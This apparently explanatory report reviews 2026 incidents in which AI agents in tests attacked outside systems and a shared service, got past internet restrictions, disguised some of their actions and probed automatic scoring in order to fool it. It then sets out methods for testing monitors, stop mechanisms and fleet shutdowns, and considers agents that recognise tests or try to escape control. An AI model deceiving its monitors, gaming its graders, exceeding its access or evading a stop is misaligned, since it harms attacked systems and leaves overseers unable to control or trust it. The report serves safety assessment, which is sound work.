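On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It locked the weights in restricted storage and took the shared service that agents had misused out of its test environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, with separate network controls at two levels.

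The planned changes to stopping are more unusual. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type, or every test that uses a given kind of agent, without finding each run. It is also working on a system that, like a lease, would end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond soon. An automatic stop is sensible here because a false trip would usually waste only a test run. The automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded but made the wrong decision. For such cases, OpenAI is writing rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause.

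AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. It will also require a reason for granting internet access and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. To address the weekend delay, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test records and closer checks on outside testing firms. It also temporarily halted training, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's own post of 31 August describes a narrower pause of several weeks, limited to its higher-risk training environments.

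Preventive measures failed again after these repairs. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It reported the incident within five days. The pause went much further than OpenAI's response in June, when it did not stop even the run that caused the alarm.

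### Gaps in the record

Most of the cases happened in tests, and many of the models ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. OpenAI and AISI had switched off filters against dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's models lacked their usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness that it gives customers could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent. If that holds in practice, rates from the tests greatly overstate the risk from a single deployed agent, but an operator running 100 times as many agents as the tests did could still expect about as many incidents.

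The organisations that ran the agents also wrote most of the accounts of the incidents. Hugging Face independently supports part of OpenAI's timeline, including the dates of the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the times between its alarms and its responses, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. For that investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 records of agents' runs. OpenAI defined the scope and could remove non-public information, though they stated that the report discloses any important removals. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

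Even the agents' records call for some caution, because in roughly 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated, an agent had made some of its actions look like different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. Both can be true if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. Investigators would then need to compare the logs with what happened on the target machines.

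The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A monitor that checked only for stolen answers would have missed much of the preparation.

Many other incidents are missing from the record. If a monitor stops an agent after its first unauthorised step, the operator has little reason to publish a report, so successful safeguards are probably under-represented. Incidents that nobody notices, which have the longest delays, cannot appear either. Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for up to 16 weeks, until another company's announcement prompted a search. The table therefore cannot give a reliable average delay or show how often monitoring succeeds.

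METR has called for independent investigations that would fill some of these gaps, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

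## How to assess these safeguards against loss of control

Published incidents cannot show how often safeguards work, so operators have to test them. The tests should run from the first warning to stopping the last copy of the agent, because detecting a departure from intended behavior achieves little if nobody acts on it.

### From detection to a completed stop

The operator needs evidence for three claims:

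- The monitor detects that the agent has departed from its task.
- A person or a program decides in time to stop the agent.
- The stop reaches every copy.

The chance that all three hold is a product:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{decided} \mid \text{detected}) \times P(\text{reached} \mid \text{decided})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second figure covers only departures the monitor has detected. If the three figures are 95, 90 and 99 per cent, their product is $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.85$. The operator would fail to stop about 15 departures in 100, even though each figure is at least 90 per cent. If the agents depart from their tasks ten times a year, the operator has a 19 per cent chance of stopping them every time.

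Improving the weakest link helps most. A perfect stop mechanism would raise the whole chain's result only to 0.855, whereas raising the decision figure from 90 to 99 per cent would raise it to 0.93. One way to improve decisions is to make stopping the default when nobody answers. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines do this for priority alerts. Suppose that in 8 of every 10 failed decisions nobody responded, and in the other 2 somebody wrongly let the agent continue. An automatic pause would fix only the first 8, raising the decision figure to 98 per cent and the result to 0.92.

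Multiplying the detection and stopping rates is misleading if they were measured on different kinds of agent. An operator might measure detection on agents that have made honest mistakes and stopping on idle agents. The product is then a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work on a hijacked agent, which may have interfered with both the monitor and the stop mechanism. It is safer to run some tests from start to finish on the same agent and record how long each stage takes.

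### Stopping a whole fleet

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a stop works on each agent with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that it halts all 700 is

$$0.999^{700} \approx 0.50$$

A stop that almost never fails on one agent therefore leaves at least one of 700 running about half the time.

| Stop works on each agent | All of 10 halted | All of 100 halted | All of 700 halted |
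|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

For a 99 per cent chance of halting all 700, the stop could fail on only about one agent in 70,000.

An operator can also cut something that all the agents share, such as their model service. If the shared cut works with probability 0.999, it halts all 700 agents except for one time in 1,000, when it halts none. It leaves an average of 0.7 agents running, the same as separate stops, but it fails less often and leaves the whole fleet running when it does. The shared cut is better if a single survivor could copy itself and rebuild the fleet, while separate stops are better if a few survivors would do little harm but 700 could cause a disaster. An operator can use both, starting with the shared cut and then ending each process separately.

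These calculations cover only agents the operator knows about. A copy missing from the inventory receives no stop command, however reliable the mechanism is. In July, OpenAI initially overlooked one version of its research models.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

A calculation like this also assumes that the operator has identified every way the stop could fail. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for the ones they missed. Older methods, such as fault trees, start from an accident and trace it back to the parts that broke. They are less useful when every part works and the accident comes from how the parts interact. For example, a monitor might correctly flag an agent's code as harmful, but only after the code has been deployed.

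System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers such cases. It comes from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst follows four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure. It shows the controllers (people or software), the control actions they can take, the process they control and the feedback they receive from it.
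3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

The third step considers four ways in which a control action can go wrong. For the command to stop an agent that defends a hospital's network, they could look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Staff see the alarm but let a hijacked agent continue |
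| Somebody takes it when it does harm | Staff stop a healthy agent in the middle of an attack |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff end the agent's process before saving the only record of its changes |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff lift a network block while copies are still running |

The causes often lie in what the controller believes. If responders think an agent has no internet access, they may let it run, which would be reasonable if they were right. They need feedback that shows which connections the agent has made, because training them to respond faster would not correct a mistaken belief.

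In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted STPA to systems that contain AI. They wrote prompts to help analysts see how AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail. The prompts cover the controller's rules for choosing actions, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the mechanisms that carry out commands, and delays. They demonstrated the framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They also stress that an AI system can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still create a hazard.

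The framework is a checklist for finding problems, so it gives no estimate of how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues had not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that change their own training, or systems without a single controller, which are some of the hardest cases for cyber agents. They also did not try to solve misalignment.

### What STPA found at a generic AI developer

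Carlucci and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent that works inside an AI company. They modelled three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers, and the agent itself, which is a controller because it changes the company's code. One of the eight hazards was that safeguards might not match the abilities of the model in use. One of the unsafe control actions was safety staff sending the kill command after the agent had already done harm.

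The researchers traced this late command to two general causes. In one, staff know they should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning reaches staff late or gets lost in the system. Both causes are relevant to OpenAI's slow response in July, although the researchers did not predict that incident.

The team also found that developers' published safety frameworks describe a power to pause or restrict an agent without specifying who holds it. The frameworks specify who can expand an agent's deployment, but not who can scale it back. Companies may have assigned these roles privately, but until they disclose who holds them, outsiders have little basis for estimating the chance of a timely decision.

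A third part of the study considered how good safeguards can weaken without anything breaking. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, engineers remove alerts that have never caught anything, and code grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each change may be sensible, but they all reduce the margin for error at the same time. A new model can have the same effect overnight, because the company tuned its monitor to the old one.

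These findings need some caution because different analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure, and a language model suggested many of the scenarios. The researchers declined to rank the hazards by likelihood because companies have not published the necessary data. STPA is therefore a good way to decide what to test, but operators still need to run the tests to find out how often something fails.

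### Planted tampering and broken parts

To test integrity monitoring, an operator can have a team tamper with an agent in known ways and check which changes the monitor detects. The team might alter a few weights, add a target to the permitted list, replace a tool or insert a false memory. The people who respond to alarms should not know when this will happen, or the test will measure how well they respond when they expect trouble.

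The operator should report results separately for each kind of tampering. Suppose a monitor catches all 80 changes to code and configuration but only 5 of 20 false memories. Its overall catch rate is 85 per cent, but an attacker who targets the memory will succeed three times in four.

Fault injection means breaking part of the safeguard on purpose. Testers can crash the monitor, fill the disk that holds its logs, delay its alerts or disconnect the server that checks signatures, and then check whether the agent stops or carries on without supervision. In earlier tests, systems that approve single actions usually refused the action when the checker failed. The same method can test a whole chain of safeguards, including the people in it, for example by disabling the pager of the person on call to see whether the alert reaches somebody else.

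Faults can also combine. A safeguard with ten parts has ten single faults but 45 pairs of faults, so testing the pairs takes much longer. Testing pairs is still worthwhile where one fault could hide another. For example, if the monitor crashes while the alert system is down, the operator may not learn about either failure.

Attack tests are meant to find weaknesses that nobody has listed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its own training environment. The models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents that the system isolates from them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends testing every outside service that a model could touch during training. This is sensible, given that agents took control of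 a shared service in the summer's incidents.

### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, the operator orders a whole fleet to stop and checks whether it does. Testing one agent at a time misses problems that appear only at scale. For example, if the stop system can handle ten agents a second, the last of 700 agents would stop 70 seconds after the first command. If each agent acts every five seconds until it is stopped, the fleet would take about 4,900 more actions in that time.

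A useful drill has several features:

- The staff on duty do not know about it beforehand, and some drills take place at night or at weekends.
- Somebody counts the survivors from outside, using network traffic, logins and requests to the model service. The control panel may list only the agents that it knows about.
- The organisers include a harmless agent that is missing from the inventory, to see whether anybody finds it.
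- The count continues for several hours, in case supervising software restarts some of the agents or delayed jobs begin.
- The organisers record when the last agent stopped as well as the average time.

The drill should also check what the agents left behind, because a stopped fleet with open accounts on clients' servers is not in a safe state. A hospital would need its fallback defences running before the drill starts. Drills interrupt work, so operators will be tempted to hold them rarely or to test only idle agents. Testing idle agents doesn't show whether a shutdown works when an agent has half-finished changes or a reason to resist.

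There is some sign that operators need this practice. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving in 2026, cited a recent incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. The article gives no details of the failure, so it is weak evidence about any particular design but a good reason to ask whether an operator has tried its switch on working agents.

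### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a stop works in all 300 trials. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a mechanism that fails occasionally will often pass 300 times in a row. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

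$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials, the operator can reasonably claim that the stop fails in less than about 1 per cent of attempts, but the record does not support a much stronger claim.

| Failure rate the operator wants to claim | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 |
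| Below 1 in 70,000 | About 210,000 |

The last row gives the rate needed for a 99 per cent chance of halting 700 agents. Software can run 210,000 trials of a single stop command, but people cannot hold that many drills. At one drill a month, even 300 would take 25 years. After 20 successful drills, the rate at which staff fail to decide in time could be as high as 14 per cent. The human decision is therefore likely to remain the least certain step, which is another argument for an automatic stop.

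A shutdown drill with 700 agents tests the stop command on 700 processes, but it tests the signing key, the network and the people on duty only once, so it does not fully count as 700 trials. If all the agents stop, the operator has learned a good deal about the processes but much less about the systems and staff they all depend on.

Repeating a test until it gives a clean result also weakens the evidence. A stop with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials in a series. If the operator runs ten such series without improving anything, the chance of at least one clean series is 40 per cent. Publishing only the clean series would be misleading, so the operator should decide on the number of trials beforehand and report every series.

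The 1 per cent figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A new model, a new harness or a larger fleet can change the failure rate, and operators cannot tell from the old trials by how much. An operator who updates the model every month may never collect enough evidence about any one version. If the stop mechanism is independent of the model, more of the old evidence remains relevant after an update.

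### Adversaries that search and agents that recognise tests

Random trials estimate how often a safeguard fails by chance, but an adversary looks for the cases in which it fails. Suppose a monitor misses one kind of harmful action in 10,000. In 300 random trials, testers have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could try 50,000 variations, with a better than 99 per cent chance of finding it. If the attacker then used that action every time, the monitor's failure rate would rise from 0.01 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

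For deliberate attacks, it is more informative to measure how much skill, time and computing power a team needs to defeat the safeguard. If a strong team fails after a month, the operator has some evidence that the safeguard will withstand attackers who are no stronger and have no more time. This evidence goes out of date quickly, because next year's models may defeat in an hour a safeguard that this year's could not defeat in a month. OpenAI's use of its strongest models as attackers is therefore valuable, but a model could conceal a gap it finds, so human testers should also attack the same system.

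Clean trials are also weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of them and behaves well whenever it does. Of 300 clean trials, only about 30 show how it behaves when it believes the work is real. Those 30 support a failure rate below about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that all 300 would have supported. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean trials provides evidence about how it behaves in real work.

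The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run. The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber agents recommends keeping descriptions of alignment tests out of the training data, so that models are less likely to recognise the tests. Neither step is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

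An agent's belief that it is being tested affects tests of enforced stops less than tests of obedience. If staff cut the power to an agent's only machine, the agent stops whether or not it believes this is a drill. But an agent might tamper with its shutdown timer only when it believes the work is real, which is a reason to inspect the stop mechanism on deployed agents too.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

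No single test covers the whole chain, so someone has to combine the results. In many industries, engineers do this with an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

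For a penetration-testing company, the main claim might be that if an agent leaves its permitted targets, the company will stop it before it does serious harm in at least 84 per cent of cases. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent is the one the company tested | Hashes and attestation | A flaw in the hardware that produces the evidence |
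| The monitor detects 95% of departures | Planted tampering and replays of past incidents | Kinds of departure that nobody thought to test |
| Somebody decides in time in 90% of cases | Unannounced drills | More alarms in real work than in the drills |
| The stop reaches every copy 99% of the time | Stand-down drills with an outside count | Copies missing from both the inventory and the count |

The last column shows a reviewer where to look and the company when the case has expired. If someone finds a copy that neither the inventory nor the count included, the last claim no longer has enough support, and neither does the main claim, which depends on it.

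OpenAI has begun to use this method for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models can behave in new and complex ways as they become more capable.

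OpenAI wants people to challenge the documents. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissenting report that identifies gaps and estimates the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case. Naming people who can veto a run would address one of the problems in the published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues examined.

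The dissenting report is a particularly good idea, since people who want to start a training run have a reason to accept weak evidence. However, all the vetoes belong to senior people at a company that earns money from its models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff too. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This would also improve the statistics, because blocked attempts are the best evidence of how often a safeguard works outside tests.

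The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, as The Indian Express notes. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. Outside readers cannot yet judge how strict these reviews are. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows less about the model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. In August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), which is some evidence that it will accept a delay to test safeguards.

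### Making permission depend on the evidence

An assurance case has more influence when an operator cannot proceed without one. The March 2026 report suggests that governments require developers and deployers of highly autonomous cyber agents to produce assurance cases, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do. The report also says that a president or minister should see a documented assessment before authorising a high-risk operation. An assurance case would suit this purpose because it would show which claims had good evidence and which did not.

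According to the report, an advanced system will probably need more than one argument that it is safe. A developer might argue both that an agent is unable to cause a certain harm and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. For most AI models, inability is easier to support. It is much harder to support for an agent built to break into well-defended networks, so the case for that agent's safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

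OpenAI has proposed a similar condition for the industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They have not explained who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have. Without an independent enforcer, a company could lower the standard when a competitor was about to overtake it.

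Secrecy also makes covert agents harder to assess. A government is unlikely to publish the case for an agent it plans to send into another country's networks. It could still give the full case to a separate agency and to the legislators who oversee covert operations. Carlucci and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for companies, which would publish summary figures and give detailed data to an auditor. The figures would include how much activity the company monitors, how long it takes to act on an alert and how many exceptions to its rules have built up. Regular reporting would help reveal safeguards that had weakened since the original approval.

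### Whether safeguards can suffice against an agent built to defeat them

Critics can accept all of this and still object that the effort is misplaced, because a highly autonomous cyber agent that tried to escape could attack its safeguards with the same skills it uses on its targets. Tests on earlier agents will not show whether the safeguards can withstand such an agent, and a formal assurance case may give ministers unwarranted confidence.

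The March 2026 report accepts much of this. It says that designing the safeguards may be as hard as building the agents, and that technical safeguards alone will probably be insufficient. It still recommends that operators use several layers of safeguards, along with legal and political controls.

An example helps to show how much the safeguards could achieve. Suppose that of every 100 departures, 95 are mistakes and 5 are deliberate attempts by the agent to escape control. The safeguards stop 85 per cent of the mistakes but only 20 per cent of the deliberate attempts. About 18 departures continue, down from 100. But if each deliberate attempt does 100 times as much harm as a mistake, the 5 attempts originally accounted for most of the harm:

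$$\text{harm without safeguards} = 95 + 5 \times 100 = 595$$

$$\text{harm with safeguards} = 95 \times 0.15 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 100 \approx 414$$

The safeguards stop 82 per cent of departures but prevent only 30 per cent of the harm. A large risk can therefore remain despite a high success rate, especially if most of the tests involve mistakes. The objection is not a reason for operators to do without the safeguards, because preventing 30 per cent of the harm is still a substantial benefit.

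The benefit also depends on what the operator does next. If the safeguards made the operator confident enough to run 50% more agents, the total harm would be about 621, slightly more than with no safeguards. The objection is therefore strongest when a government or company treats the safeguards as permission to do something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. The March 2026 report similarly concludes that if operators cannot meet its technical, legal and policy standards, the risk of catastrophic damage probably makes these agents unjustifiable for high-risk uses.

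An operator can weaken the objection by relying on shutoff methods that the agent cannot block, such as closing its account with the model supplier, and by keeping the weights where the agent cannot copy them. Operators can more easily gather good evidence about where the weights are than about what a very capable agent would do if it wanted to escape.

### How the verdict varies with the agent and the harm

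The strength of the evidence depends on how bad a loss of control the operator wants to prevent and whether the operator can reach the agent.

| Degree of loss of control | Connected agent | Disconnected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Good: drills and daily records can support a measured failure rate | Moderate: rehearsals are possible, but the operator may never hear about failures in the field |
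| Bounded loss of control | Moderate: the operator can rehearse parts of the response, and outside cuts give some protection | Weak: it depends on safeguards aboard the agent and on other organisations |
| Strict loss of control | Weak: no test record can be long enough, so limits on the agent's abilities and access have to carry the argument | Very weak: the same limits are harder to check and impossible to enforce once the agent has gone |

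Deviations happen often enough for an operator to learn from them. A company can record how often its agents exceeded their limits, how quickly staff reacted and how much had to be repaired. It can correct a wrong estimate after a few minor failures.

An operator cannot learn about strict loss of control by trial and error, since it is permanent by definition. To support a failure rate below one in a million, an operator would need about 3 million realistic trials without a failure. There is also no record of past events from which to calculate a rate. The better argument for safety at present is that agents lack some of what they would need to escape control. The March 2026 researchers consider self-sustaining rogue agents unlikely among the first highly autonomous systems, because these would have to obtain computing power, stay focused on their own aims and resist everyone trying to shut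 them down. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so developers should reassess it for every new model.

For a disconnected agent, the chain can look stronger than it is. The onboard monitor decides automatically, so no person can delay the decision or get it wrong. With the other figures unchanged, the result is $0.95 \times 1 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, compared with 0.85 for the connected agent. But both figures come from a friendly test range. In the field, an opponent may control the machine on which the monitor runs, and the operator cannot count the survivors. A government should therefore refuse permission for such an operation if the failure of every safeguard aboard the agent would cause a disaster that nobody else could contain.
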